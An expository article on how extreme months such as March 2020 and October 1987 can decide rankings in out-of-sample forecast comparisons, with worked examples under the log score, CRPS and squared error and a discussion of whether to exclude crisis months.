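# Outlier months in out-of-sample forecast comparisons

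## How forecasts are scored, and how one month can outweigh years

Out-of-sample evaluation means judging a forecasting model on outcomes that were not used to fit it. Economists use it for forecasts of inflation and stock returns, and meteorologists use it for forecasts of rainfall. They score each forecast once the outcome is known, average each model's scores over a test period, and rank the models by their averages.

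Averages are sensitive to extreme values, and economic data include some very extreme ones. A crisis month is a month (or a quarter or a day, in data of that frequency) whose outcome is far outside the range that was likely under the models. October 2008 and March 2020 are the usual examples. Such a month can lower every model's average score and determine which model ranks first, even in a test that runs for years. Researchers disagree about whether to count these months in full, leave them out, limit their weight, or report them separately.

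### Expanding and rolling windows

How well a model fits the data it was fitted to is a poor guide to how well it forecasts, because a flexible enough model can fit almost anything. The loss on future data is by definition unknown, as *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (2025) points out, so researchers estimate it by holding back the later part of a series. They fit the model on data up to some month, forecast the next month, and record the score, then move forward one month and repeat.

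Models can be fitted on an expanding window, which keeps all the data from the start of the series, or a rolling window, which drops the oldest month each time it adds a new one. Most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially for short series, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail sales forecasts. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) is a typical macroeconomic case. It starts with a fitting sample from 1960 to 1999, forecasts up to four quarters ahead, adds one quarter, re-estimates every model, and repeats the process to the end of the data. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, used rolling windows. They forecast each daily return on the S&P 500 share index from the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years, and scored 7,324 such forecasts between December 1976 and December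 2005.

Few tests are that long. Each month used for testing cannot be used in the first fit, and ten years of monthly data yield only 120 scores.

### Scores for single numbers and for distributions

The simplest forecast is a single number, usually scored by its mean squared forecast error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. A lower score is better. The score does not reflect how much uncertainty the forecaster attached to the number.

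A predictive density carries that information. It is the probability distribution that a model issues for an outcome before anyone knows the outcome. If $p_t$ is the density for month $t$ and $y_t$ is what happened, the log score is

$$\ln p_t(y_t),$$

the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better. The unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat means that one forecast gave the outcome a density about 2.7 times as high as the other did. Many papers put a minus sign in front and minimise the result. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a review of the field, note that both conventions are in use and that most of the more recent literature minimises. The ranking of the models is the same either way.

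The log score depends only on the forecast's density at the return that occurred. If the return is −17%, a forecast that put a lot of probability on −15% gets no credit for being close. Geweke and Amisano recall an old result that no other proper score has this property, apart from rescaled versions of the log score.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does take distance into account. It measures how far the whole forecast distribution lies from the outcome, in the units of the outcome, and lower is better. With $F$ for the cumulative distribution function of the forecast,

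$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz .$$

Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, the guide to a software package, give an equivalent form of the CRPS that is easier to read, $\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|$, where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome $y$. The second offsets part of that distance, and the offset is larger when the forecast is more spread out. Economists often report both the CRPS and the log score. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) describes the log score as the broadest measure of density accuracy in common use and says that some researchers see advantages in the CRPS.

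Both are proper scoring rules. A score $S$ for which higher is better is proper if

$$\mathbb E_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for all distributions } F \text{ and } G .$$

The inequality means that a forecaster who believes the outcome follows $G$ cannot raise the expected score by reporting another distribution $F$. (It reverses for scores where lower is better.) This guarantee holds only in expectation, so over a finite number of months a wrong forecast can still beat the right one. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that when every forecast is somewhat wrong, two proper scores may rank the forecasts differently even with unlimited data.

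To compare two models, one subtracts one model's score from the other's in the same month. This is the score difference, $d_t$, and its average over the $n$ months of the test, $\bar d$, settles the ranking. The Diebold–Mariano test is the standard check on whether that average could be zero in the long run. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, write the statistic as

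$$\frac{\sqrt n\;\bar d}{\hat\sigma},$$

where, for forecasts one month ahead, $\hat\sigma$ can simply be the standard deviation of the monthly score differences. For longer horizons it also has to allow for correlation between neighbouring months, whose forecast errors overlap. The test therefore divides the average score difference by its standard error, and under regularity conditions it compares the result with a standard normal distribution. A crisis month enters both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which can make the test misleading.

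### A 4% model, a 5% model and a month of −17%

Take an investment whose monthly returns, in ordinary times, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 4%. Model A forecasts exactly this distribution every month. Model B also forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0, but with a standard deviation of 5%, so it overstates ordinary risk by a quarter. With returns in percent, the log score of a normal forecast is

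$$-\ln\sigma-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

and A's score minus B's comes to

$$d=\ln\tfrac54-\frac{y^2}{2}\Big(\frac1{16}-\frac1{25}\Big)=0.223-0.01125\,y^2 .$$

A can gain at most 0.223 nats on B in one month, when the return is exactly zero. A scores higher as long as the return lies within about 4.45% of zero, which happens in 73% of ordinary months. Beyond that, B scores higher, and its lead grows without limit as the return moves further from zero. In ordinary months $y^2$ averages 16, so A's average gain is $0.223-0.180=0.043$ nats.

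In a month of −17%, A's log score is −11.3 and B's is −8.3. The difference of 3.03 nats in B's favour means that B gave this outcome about 21 times the density that A did. A's average gain over B in an ordinary month is 0.043 nats, so this one month cancels the gain from about 70 ordinary months, or nearly six years.

In a five-year test with one such month, A gains $59\times0.0431=2.55$ nats in the ordinary months and loses 3.03 in the crisis month, so B wins by about half a nat. In a ten-year test with the same models and the same crisis month, there are 119 ordinary months instead of 59, so A gains 5.13 nats, loses 3.03, and wins by 2.1.

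These totals assume that the ordinary months turn out exactly average, but the score difference in those months has a standard deviation of about 0.25 nats, six times its mean. If the 59 ordinary months are drawn at random, B wins a little under 60% of the five-year tests that contain the crash. Without a crash, it would win roughly 10% of five-year tests by luck. B wins about 20% of the ten-year tests that contain the crash.

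B scored higher than A in the crisis month because it gave such a large loss a higher probability, but it did not predict the crash. A return of −17% or worse should occur about once in 94,000 months (7,800 years) under A and about once in 250 years under B, so under either forecast nobody now alive should expect to see one. B has the higher average log score in the long run only if such months occur more often than about once in 71 months. A five-year test with a single crash provides very little information about that frequency.

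The size of the fall matters a great deal because the return is squared. A month of −12% would cancel 32 ordinary months, and one of −25% would cancel 158.

A margin of 0.043 nats is realistic, since published comparisons have margins of the same order. The best single model in Geweke and Amisano's comparison was a GARCH model (in which volatility rises after large shocks) with Student-t shocks instead of normal ones. It beat the version with normal shocks by 257 nats over the 7,324 days, or 0.035 nats a day. It beat the runner-up by 19 nats in 29 years, about the total from six outcomes with a score difference as large as that of the −17% month.

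### The same month under the CRPS

Jordan and colleagues give closed formulas for the CRPS of common distributions, so the example is easy to repeat with that score. In ordinary months A's CRPS averages 2.257 percentage points and B's 2.288, so A is better by 0.031 (lower is better). In the month of −17%, A scores 14.74 and B 14.18, so B is better by 0.563. That offsets A's advantage over 18 ordinary months, compared with 70 under the log score, so A now wins the five-year test as well as the ten-year one. B would win only a test of about a year and a half or less that included this month.

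This happens because the score has two terms, one for the average distance $\mathbb E|X-y|$ between forecast and outcome and one for the forecast's spread. When the outcome is far from anything in the forecast, the average distance is practically the same for both models, here 17 points, so the gap between their scores comes from their spread terms. For normal forecasts, the spread terms differ by $(5-4)/\sqrt\pi=0.564$, however bad the month. The −17% month is already practically at this ceiling, so a −25% month would also cancel 18 ordinary months, compared with 158 under the log score.

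The number of ordinary months needed to offset an outlier month therefore depends on the score as well as on the month. Both scores are proper, and both rank A first over a long enough run of ordinary months. They differ in how much B can gain from its wider distribution when the outcome is extreme. Other scores are designed to reduce the effect of extreme outcomes further.

### A forecast with heavier tails

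B does better in the crash only because its forecasts are always too wide. A forecast can also put more probability in the tails while keeping the ordinary spread. Suppose a third model forecasts a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 4%. In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues similarly compare a standard normal distribution with a Student-t distribution that has 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance.

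The Student-t forecast has a log score of about −7.9 in the month of −17%, better than A's −11.3 and B's −8.3. Gustafsson and Villani (2026) explain in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* that the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from the centre, while a Student-t density has polynomial tails, so its logarithm falls far more slowly. In quiet times, the Student-t forecast averages only 0.025 nats a month less than A, and 0.018 more than B. Its gain of 3.4 nats over A in the crisis month offsets its shortfall over about 135 ordinary months, more than eleven years.

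Under the CRPS, the same forecast is the worst of the three in the crisis month, scoring 14.87 against A's 14.74 (lower is better). Its heavier tail puts more density at −17%, but the bulk of its distribution is closer to zero than A's, and the CRPS depends mainly on where the bulk lies. A heavy-tailed model's good performance in crises may therefore depend on the score used, which is worth checking before choosing the model for that reason.

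Real models rarely come with a density formula, so researchers often estimate the density at the outcome by averaging over thousands of simulated parameter values. Far out in the tail, a handful of draws dominates the average, so the estimate is noisy and its logarithm is too low on average. Gustafsson and Villani demonstrate this in a three-variable model of the US economy with normal errors, tested on 200 quarters from 1970 to 2019. Much of the simulation error came from the third quarter of 1980, when the Federal Reserve's policy rate fell unexpectedly during Paul Volcker's campaign against inflation. Even with 20,000 draws, that quarter alone could make repeated runs on the same data differ by 4 to 5 nats, more than the entire gap between A and B in the worked example. In five runs with 5,000 draws each, the standard method selected five different values, from 0.30 to 0.80, for the setting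 that governs how strongly the model shrinks its coefficients. A more stable estimator, which takes the difference between two whole-sample quantities, selected 0.50 once and 0.55 four times. With Student-t errors in the model, the third quarter of 1980 no longer destabilised the standard method. Simulation error in a crisis month can therefore change a ranking, regardless of which model forecast that month better.

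### A common collapse and a changed ranking

Comparing the three forecasts shows that a crisis month has two effects, which discussions of outliers tend to treat as one. The table gives log scores in nats. Each test contains one month of −17%, and every other month is assigned the average score for an ordinary month.

| Forecast | Ordinary month | Month of −17% | Five-year average | Ten-year average |
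|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: normal, 4% | −2.805 | −11.3 | −2.947 | −2.876 |
| B: normal, 5% | −2.848 | −8.3 | −2.939 | −2.894 |
| Student-t, 4% | −2.830 | −7.9 | −2.916 | −2.873 |

The crash lowers every forecast's average score, a drop called the collapse here. In the five-year test, the collapse is 0.142 nats a month for A, 0.091 for B and 0.085 for the Student-t forecast. Even the smallest is about twice the 0.043 nats that separate the best forecast from the worst in ordinary months. A chart of the averages would show a large drop for all three models, and a reader might conclude that the month had ruined the comparison.

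But the drop itself doesn't affect the ranking. In the crisis month A scores 8.5 nats below its own ordinary average, and B scores 5.5 below its own. The part they share cancels when one subtracts B's score from A's. With $\bar d_{\text{ord}}$ for the average score difference in the ordinary months and $d_{\text{crisis}}$ for the difference in the crisis month, the average over a test of $n$ months is

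$$\bar d=\frac{(n-1)\,\bar d_{\text{ord}}+d_{\text{crisis}}}{n}.$$

The formula does not include the level of the scores. The crisis month reverses the order of two models only if $d_{\text{crisis}}$ has the opposite sign to $\bar d_{\text{ord}}$ and is more than $n-1$ times as large in absolute value. Over five years in the table, the crash reverses two pairs, changing the order from A, Student-t, B to Student-t, B, A. Over ten years, A is ahead of B again but still trails the Student-t forecast by 0.003 nats a month.

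If all models fail equally in the crisis month, the difference between their scores that month, $d_{\text{crisis}}$, is zero. Suppose B had also scored −11.3 in the crisis month. A's average lead over the five years would then be 0.0424 nats a month with that month included and 0.0431 without it. Leaving the month out would raise both models' average scores by about 0.14 nats but would not change their ranking.

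The level of a log score means little by itself because it depends on the unit of measurement. Writing returns as decimals (−0.17 instead of −17%) adds 4.6 nats to every score in the table, so A's −11.3 becomes −6.7, but the differences between scores don't change.

The mean squared forecast error does not separate the three models, because all three forecast a return of zero and so have the same squared error every month. That error averages 16 in ordinary months and is 289 in the crash, which raises the five-year mean from 16 to 20.6 for each model. The crash can change a ranking on this score only if the point forecasts differ. Suppose a model forecasts −1% every month with no evidence for it. In ordinary months, its squared error averages 1 point more than that of a zero forecast. In the crash month, when the return is −17%, its squared error is 256, compared with 289 for the zero forecast,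 and this 33-point advantage offsets the extra error from 33 ordinary months.

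## Comparisons that one episode decided

The −17% month in the worked example was hypothetical, but real tests contain outcomes much further outside the forecasts. Some published comparisons give enough detail to calculate how much of the result came from one such outcome.

### March 2020 and the dispersion of stock returns

Ataei, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed case in *Two Faces of Financial Chaos*. They forecast an index of how much individual stocks' returns differ. The index is high when some stocks rise sharply while others fall, even if the market as a whole hardly moves. They compute the index daily for the 1,000 largest US stocks, average it over each month and take the logarithm.

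The test compares one-month-ahead forecasts from 18 models over the 252 months from January 2005 to December 2025. Ataei and colleagues re-estimated every model each January on all the data up to the preceding December. The forecasts for March 2020 therefore used parameters estimated on data that ended in December 2019.

Three of the models are versions of a heterogeneous autoregression (HAR) that differ mainly in the distribution of their shocks. They predict the index from its latest value, its averages over periods of up to a year, and other variables such as the variance implied by option prices. The normal and Student-t models are named for their shock distributions. The burst model adds a positive, exponentially distributed jump to each month's normal shock, which gives its forecasts a heavy upper tail.

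In March 2020 the index rose far above all three forecasts. The log scores were −26.6 for the normal model, −10.0 for the Student-t model and −8.7 for the burst model. A normal forecast with a standard deviation of 0.3, about the typical size of these models' errors, scores −26.6 when the outcome is a little over seven standard deviations from its centre. The burst model's density at the same outcome was more than 50 million times the normal model's.

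Over the whole test, the burst model was 22.4 nats ahead of the normal model, and 17.8 of those nats came from March 2020. The Student-t model was 16.7 nats ahead of the normal model, and 16.6 of those came from March 2020. In the other 251 months, its heavier tails added a total of 0.1 nats to its lead.

The table shows these three models and four others. Log scores are in nats, and the mean squared forecast error covers all 252 months. Ataei and colleagues report the March 2020 scores of the three models above. The other four scores, calculated from the two averages, are accurate to about a quarter of a nat.

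| Model | Average log score, all months | Average without March 2020 | March 2020 alone | Mean squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | −0.441 | −0.385 | −14.5 | 0.130 |
| Plain HAR, normal shocks | −0.324 | −0.212 | −28.4 | 0.102 |
| HAR with more predictors, normal shocks | −0.320 | −0.215 | −26.6 | 0.101 |
| The same, with variance that depends on last month's index | −0.315 | −0.217 | −24.9 | 0.100 |
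| The same, Student-t shocks | −0.253 | −0.214 | −10.0 | 0.101 |
| The same, bursts | −0.231 | −0.197 | −8.7 | 0.101 |
| Three regimes, bursts | −0.259 | −0.231 | −7.3 | 0.104 |

March 2020 lowered the average score of all 18 models, by between 0.022 and 0.112 nats a month, and plain HAR's fell the most. Plain HAR ranks twelfth with March 2020 in the test and joint sixth without it, just ahead of the Student-t model. The three-regime model, in which the index switches between calm, turbulent and highly chaotic periods, leads plain HAR by 0.065 nats a month over the full test but trails it by 0.019 without March 2020.

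A Bayesian version of the burst model, with added predictors based on the news, has the best average both with March 2020 (−0.205) and without it (−0.172), even though that month decided several of the comparisons between pairs of models.

The burst model also has a small advantage over the Student-t model of 5.7 nats, of which just over one comes from March 2020. Ataei and colleagues attribute this advantage to skewness, since large surprises in the index are mostly upward and a Student-t distribution is symmetric. The advantage accumulates over the whole sample, but a Diebold–Mariano test can't distinguish it from zero (the statistic is 0.82, and the usual threshold is about 2).

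Almost none of this is visible in the CRPS, which averages 0.172 for the normal model, 0.171 for the Student-t model and 0.169 for the burst model (lower is better). The ceiling from the worked example applies here too.

### October 1987 in 29 years of daily returns

A longer test gives one outcome less influence, but it doesn't remove the problem. Geweke and Amisano scored 29 times as many forecasts of the S&P 500 as there are months in the dispersion test. The lead of the winner, GARCH with Student-t shocks (t-GARCH), over the other five models varied greatly:

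| Model | Nats behind t-GARCH over 7,324 days |
|---|---|
| Normal mixture model, with hidden states that change over time | 19 |
| Stochastic volatility, in which volatility has random shocks of its own | 143 |
| EGARCH, in which falls and rises can affect volatility differently | 232 |
| GARCH with normal shocks | 257 |
| Normal distribution with constant volatility, refitted daily | 1,253 |

These totals don't show which days produced the leads, but the test includes 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. According to *Stock Market Crash Risk, 1926–2006* (2008), that was the only day between the Second World War and 2006 when the US stock market moved by more than 10%. There were seven such days between 1929 and 1932.

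By a rough calculation, that one day in 29 years could account for 15% to 72% of t-GARCH's 257-nat lead over GARCH. This assumes that the two forecasts had the same standard deviation that day and that the Student-t distribution had 5 degrees of freedom. If the standard deviation was 2%, the 20% fall was ten standard deviations, and the Student-t forecast scored about 40 nats higher than the normal one. If it was 1%, the fall was twenty standard deviations, and the difference was about 185 nats.

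The range is wide because the normal log score squares the distance. A few turbulent days before the crash would have raised the volatility forecast and considerably reduced the normal model's loss. The calculation is less informative about the 19-nat lead over the mixture model, which also has heavy tails. But a single day on which the two models' forecasts differed greatly could have produced a lead that small.

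Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, argue for checking each model on its own as well as comparing it with others. They compare five models of the same returns by their predictive densities, then look at where the outcomes fell within each model's forecast distributions. If a model is right, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. They found that each method revealed strengths and weaknesses that the other missed.

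Their companion paper on the mixture model, *Hierarchical Markov Normal Mixture Models with Applications to Financial Asset Returns* (2007), explains that the model that ranks first may still describe extreme losses badly. In its example, a model gives a fall of more than ten standard deviations a probability of $10^{-10}$, which on daily data means about once in 40 million years. An investor who relied on that model would treat October 1987 as an event that will never recur.

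In the same paper, the ranking of t-GARCH and the best mixture model reversed when the data used for fitting changed, although the test days stayed the same. With a rolling window of 1,250 days, t-GARCH finished slightly ahead. With an expanding window that began in 1972, the mixture models gained up to about 200 nats, t-GARCH did not improve, and the best mixture model beat every competitor by more than 200 nats. The paper interprets the improvement as a sign that the mixture model describes a stable process. October 1987 may also have contributed, since it drops out of a rolling window after about five years but stays in an expanding one.

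A model's total score can also understate how useful the model is when combined with others. Geweke and Amisano formed a pool, a weighted average of the models' densities, and chose the weights that gave the highest log score. Three of the six models received positive weights. The mixture model's weight was the smallest of these, but removing that model lowered the pool's log score the most, by 31 nats, compared with 19 for EGARCH and 16 for t-GARCH.

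Under the log score, a small weight on a model can be very valuable on a few days. Suppose a model has a weight of 10% in a pool and one day gives the outcome a log density 20 nats higher than the other models do. The pool's log score that day is only 2.3 nats below that model's and nearly 18 nats above the others'. On any other day, the 10% weight can lower the pool's score by at most 0.11 nats. A model can therefore score worse than the others on most days, and even in total, and still be worth keeping for the days when they score very badly.

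### The 1970s oil shock and the prediction of stock returns

The models above forecast whole distributions, but a large literature on stock returns uses point forecasts. These studies usually forecast the equity premium, which is the return on shares above the return on a safe asset, and use the average premium in past data as the benchmark. A predictor such as the dividend yield is useful out of sample if forecasts based on it have a lower mean squared error than that average.

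Goyal and Welch tested many such predictors in 2008. According to Rossi's 2019 survey, *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities*, they found that most of the models that had once done well did so mainly because of the oil shock of the early 1970s, and that most of these models had more recently forecast worse than the historical average. Rossi also cites Pesaran and Timmermann, who found that oil prices were an important predictor of stock prices in the 1970s but not afterwards.

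An episode that lasts many months can affect this kind of comparison even more than a single crash, because most of the predictors move slowly. Suppose the average premium is 0.5% a month and the benchmark always forecasts that. Another model, using a worthless predictor, forecasts 0% for some years and 1% for others. In ordinary times its squared error is higher than the benchmark's by an average of 0.25.

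Now suppose that prices fall by 8% in each of five months while the rival is in one of its 0% periods. Its squared error is 64 each month, compared with 72.25 for the benchmark. It gains 8.25 a month, or 41.25 in total, which offsets its losses in 165 ordinary months (almost 14 years). A chart would show five successes in a row, all due to the predictor's chance position when the fall began.

Luck is one explanation for a record like that of the 1970s. Timmermann, whose work Rossi also discusses, offers another, which is that some predictors do work for a time, until investors notice them and trade the pattern away. Rossi mentions a study by Sullivan, Timmermann and White in which some trading rules stopped succeeding soon after they were published.

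The average score over a long test cannot distinguish these explanations, because both imply a large gain in one period and little or none later. Under either, someone choosing a model today should not expect the gains of the 1970s to continue. The explanations differ on whether to look for new predictors, since Timmermann's allows for short periods when one works.

The oil shock also shows that an influential episode can last more than one month. In the example above, dropping only the worst month of the long decline would preserve most of the rival's gain. To exclude the whole episode, a researcher would have to decide when it began and ended, and a persistent predictor can gain from the recovery as well as from the fall.

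### Autumn 2008

The oil shock made some predictors look better than they later proved to be. A crisis can also hide a relationship that holds in most other months. Camponovo, Scaillet and Trojani (2016), in *Predictability Hidden by Anomalous Observations*, argue that this happened to the relationship between stock returns and the dividend yield.

They first simulated the problem by generating 1,000 samples of 180 months in which they knew whether a predictor affected returns. In each sample they then replaced about 4% of the returns, around seven months, with a value three times the largest in the sample. When the predictor did have an effect, standard tests became much less likely to detect it. The tests were less prone to the opposite error of finding an effect where there was none.

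Camponovo and colleagues then applied a more resistant method to US data. It gives less weight to months that depart strongly from the estimated relationship between predictor and return. A very large return alone does not reduce a month's weight. If the dividend yield was also extreme beforehand, the month may be among the most informative in the sample. They warn that discarding such months by eye could bias the result.

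With this method, the dividend yield was a significant predictor at the 5% level in every 180-month window between January 1980 and December 2010. Standard tests gave weaker and less consistent results. For January 1995 to December 2010, they showed no significant effect even at the 10% level. Camponovo and colleagues attribute the difference largely to fewer than about 5% of the observations, or at most nine months in a 180-month window. These include October 1987, September 2001, August 2002 and September 2008, when Lehman Brothers defaulted. The influential observations were most frequent during the technology-stock bubble and the financial crisis.

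In the dispersion test, March 2020 changed the ranking through its own score. These crisis months instead change the estimated coefficient, and with it every later forecast, because they are in the data used to fit the regression. A month can affect a comparison in both ways, and excluding it from the scores does not undo its effect on the fitted models.

Camponovo and colleagues report that their estimates also forecast the next month's return better than the standard estimates and the historical average did. This supports their view that the relationship is real, but it contrasts with the poor recent record Goyal and Welch found for most predictors. Both findings can be true if a few months distorted the standard estimates badly enough to spoil the forecasts that followed.

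Rossi compares the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of US output growth with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both made three quarters ahead. Both were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, and both seriously underestimated the recession that followed, the survey by more. In the recovery, the Federal Reserve overestimated growth by more than the survey did. A test would therefore tend to favour the Federal Reserve if it ended with the recession, and the survey if it began afterwards.

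Rossi also describes a study by Ng and Wright of the economic indicators that might have given warning. Some would have helped, but they differed from those that were useful in normal times. Ranking indicators by their average record before 2007 would therefore have been a poor guide to which ones to watch.

The dispersion test also included autumn 2008, which had much less effect than March 2020. Ataei and colleagues estimate that the upward burst in September 2008 was the second largest since 1990. It multiplied the index by about 2.3, compared with 3.4 in March 2020. Across all months other than March 2020, the Student-t model gained only 0.1 nats on the normal model. Losses in quieter months offset any gain it made in autumn 2008. A test ending in December 2019 would have shown almost no benefit from the heavier tails.

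### Heavier tails and better timing

A model can score well in a crisis because its forecasts changed beforehand, either by moving towards the bad outcome or by becoming wider. It can also score well because its forecasts always assign more probability to extreme outcomes. Only a change beforehand gives any warning, and nearly all of the gain in the dispersion test came from the constant extra probability on extremes.

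The normal, Student-t and burst models had the same mean squared forecast error, 0.101, so their point forecasts were about equally good. Another version let the variance depend on the previous month's index, so its forecasts could widen when markets became turbulent. In March 2020 it scored only about 1.7 nats more than the normal model with constant variance, while the model with Student-t shocks scored 16.6 nats more.

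The random walk, which forecasts that next month's index will equal this month's, had the largest squared errors of the seven models in the table and ranked last of all 18, with or without March 2020. In that month, however, it scored about 14 nats more than plain HAR. Because its errors are usually larger, its forecasts are wider, like those of model B in the worked example. It may also have benefited from giving the latest month full weight, since the turmoil had already begun in late February.

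Timing matters more with daily returns. In Geweke and Amisano's test, GARCH with normal shocks finished 996 nats ahead of the normal distribution with constant volatility, and changing the shocks from normal to Student-t added another 257. Forecasting when volatility would be high therefore improved the score almost four times as much as heavier tails did. Daily volatility is easier to anticipate because turbulent days tend to follow one another, though the first day of a crisis is harder to anticipate because it often follows a calm one.

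GARCH with normal shocks therefore has a large advantage once a crisis is under way but can still forecast badly when one starts. *Time series analysis for financial market meltdowns* presents evidence that such models would have predicted both the crash of October 1987 and the crisis that began in the US mortgage market in 2007 badly.

The oil-shock gains were in mean squared forecast error, which depends only on the point forecasts, so they cannot have come from heavier tails. The point forecasts were closer to the outcomes, either by luck or because of a relationship that later disappeared.

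Lopes and Polson, in *Particle Learning for Fat-tailed Distributions*, estimate how heavy the tails should be and update the estimate with each new observation. They also compare heavy-tailed and normal shocks with a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models gave to all the data so far. For Bayesian forecasts, the logarithm of this ratio is the running total of the differences in log score, so one day like 19 October 1987 could move it by tens of nats. That is reasonable for judging how heavy the tails are, since extreme outcomes carry much of the information about them. But it would provide very little evidence about whether the winning model could distinguish dangerous months from quiet ones in advance.

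## The case for counting every month in full

On one view, every month in the test period should enter the average with its full score, however extreme the outcome. If a model gave the outcome of March 2020 almost no probability, its average score should reflect that. Lerch and colleagues study what happens when analysts pick out extreme outcomes, and conclude that scoring all available cases is arguably the only remedy. The arguments for this view come from the theory of scoring rules, Bayesian statistics and work on heavy-tailed risks.

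### Why dropping months by outcome rewards misreporting

A proper scoring rule no longer rewards honest forecasts once a month's weight in the average depends on what happened in it. Lerch and colleagues set out the proof, which they credit to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. Let $S$ be a proper score, $g$ the true density of the outcome, $f$ the density that the forecaster reports, and $w(y)\ge 0$ a weight that depends on the outcome. The expected weighted score is

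$$\mathbb E_g\big[w(Y)\,S(f,Y)\big]=\int w(y)\,g(y)\,S(f,y)\,dy=c\int h(y)\,S(f,y)\,dy,$$

$$\text{where}\quad h(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{c}\quad\text{and}\quad c=\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz .$$

The last integral is the expected score of $f$ when outcomes follow $h$ instead of $g$. Since $S$ is proper, the best report is then $h$. A forecaster who believes $g$ therefore does best by reporting a density proportional to $w(y)g(y)$, which overstates the probability of outcomes with more weight and understates the probability of those with less.

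Leaving out crisis months means setting $w$ to 0 for a crisis outcome and to 1 for any other. (Months with zero weight still count in the number of months, but this rescales every model's average by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.) If 2% of months are crises, $c$ is 0.98. The best report gives crises zero probability and multiplies the density everywhere else by $1/0.98$, which adds $-\ln 0.98=0.020$ nats to the log score in every remaining month.

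Suppose that returns follow model A's distribution, normal with a standard deviation of 4%, in 98% of months. In the other 2%, the crises, they are uniformly distributed between −15% and −35%. An honest forecaster reports this mixture, while A assigns almost no probability to such large falls. If the analyst drops the crises, A scores 0.020 nats higher than the honest forecaster in every remaining month. This lead hardly varies, so even a short test would find it significant. If the analyst includes the crises, A gains an average of about one nat between one crisis and the next, then loses at least 2.5 nats in the crisis itself, and 4.4 if the return is −17%.

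The reward for ignoring crises looks small, but so are the margins in many comparisons. If crises make up one month in 252, as March 2020 did in the dispersion test, the reward is 0.004 nats a month. A's average lead over B in ordinary months was 0.043 nats. Without March 2020, the average scores of four of the seven models in the earlier table lie within 0.005 nats of one another.

### Selecting the extremes and excluding them

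Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation in which they know which forecast is best. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$, with variance 1/3, and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecast uses $\mu$ and the noise variance. The unconditional forecast uses only the overall distribution of outcomes, which is standard normal. The "extremist" forecast also uses $\mu$ but adds 2.5 to it every time. The table gives average scores over 10,000 outcomes and over the largest 5% of them.

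| Forecast | Squared error, all | Squared error, top 5% | Log score, all | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | −5.90 | −1.88 |

The extremist forecast is by far the worst overall and the best on the top 5%, under both scores. Very high outcomes are mostly cases where the noise was large and positive. When the outcome is 2, $\mu$ averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is 1.33 too low on average, whereas the extremist forecast is 1.17 too high. In versions of the simulation with little noise, the perfect forecast also scored best on the extremes, but economic forecasting is closer to the noisy versions.

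Lerch and colleagues then compared four models of US output growth and inflation over 106 quarters, from 1985 to mid-2011. Two were autoregressions, which forecast a series from its own recent past. One of these was plain, and the other let its coefficients and volatility drift over time. The other two models were the same pair applied to growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together. Over all quarters, the drifting autoregression ranked first for both variables, one and four quarters ahead, under both the log score and the CRPS.

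When Lerch and colleagues kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total, the plain autoregression ranked first in all four comparisons for growth. Four quarters ahead, the drifting version fell from first place to last on the log score, with −3.32 against the plain version's −2.01. They computed these log scores as if every forecast were normally distributed, which may exaggerate the penalty for a large miss. When they kept only the quarters with inflation above 0.98%, the four-variable model with fixed coefficients ranked first in three of the four inflation comparisons, and the plain autoregression ranked first in the other. All four models also appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hard to believe.

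Weather forecasters have seen the same reversal in far more data. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally had the lowest squared error on the records that occurred. But it had forecast one and a half times as many heat records as there were, and 65% of those forecasts were false alarms, compared with 29% for Aurora, one of the AI models. The squared error was averaged only over observed records, so it left out the false alarms. On a score that includes them, the AI models did better at longer horizons. That score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, and the rankings differed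 mainly because some models predicted extremes more often than others.

These studies keep only the extremes, whereas an analyst who leaves out a crisis month keeps everything else. The theorem covers both kinds of selection, but excluding extremes distorts forecasts much less. In the simulation, a forecaster who expects to be judged only on the top 5% should add about 1.4 to each forecast. One who expects the analyst to drop the top 5% should subtract about 0.07, which improves the squared error by less than 1%. The first adjustment is 19 times the second, the ratio of 95% to 5%. So the simulation's dramatic reversal doesn't show what dropping one month in a hundred would do to point forecasts.

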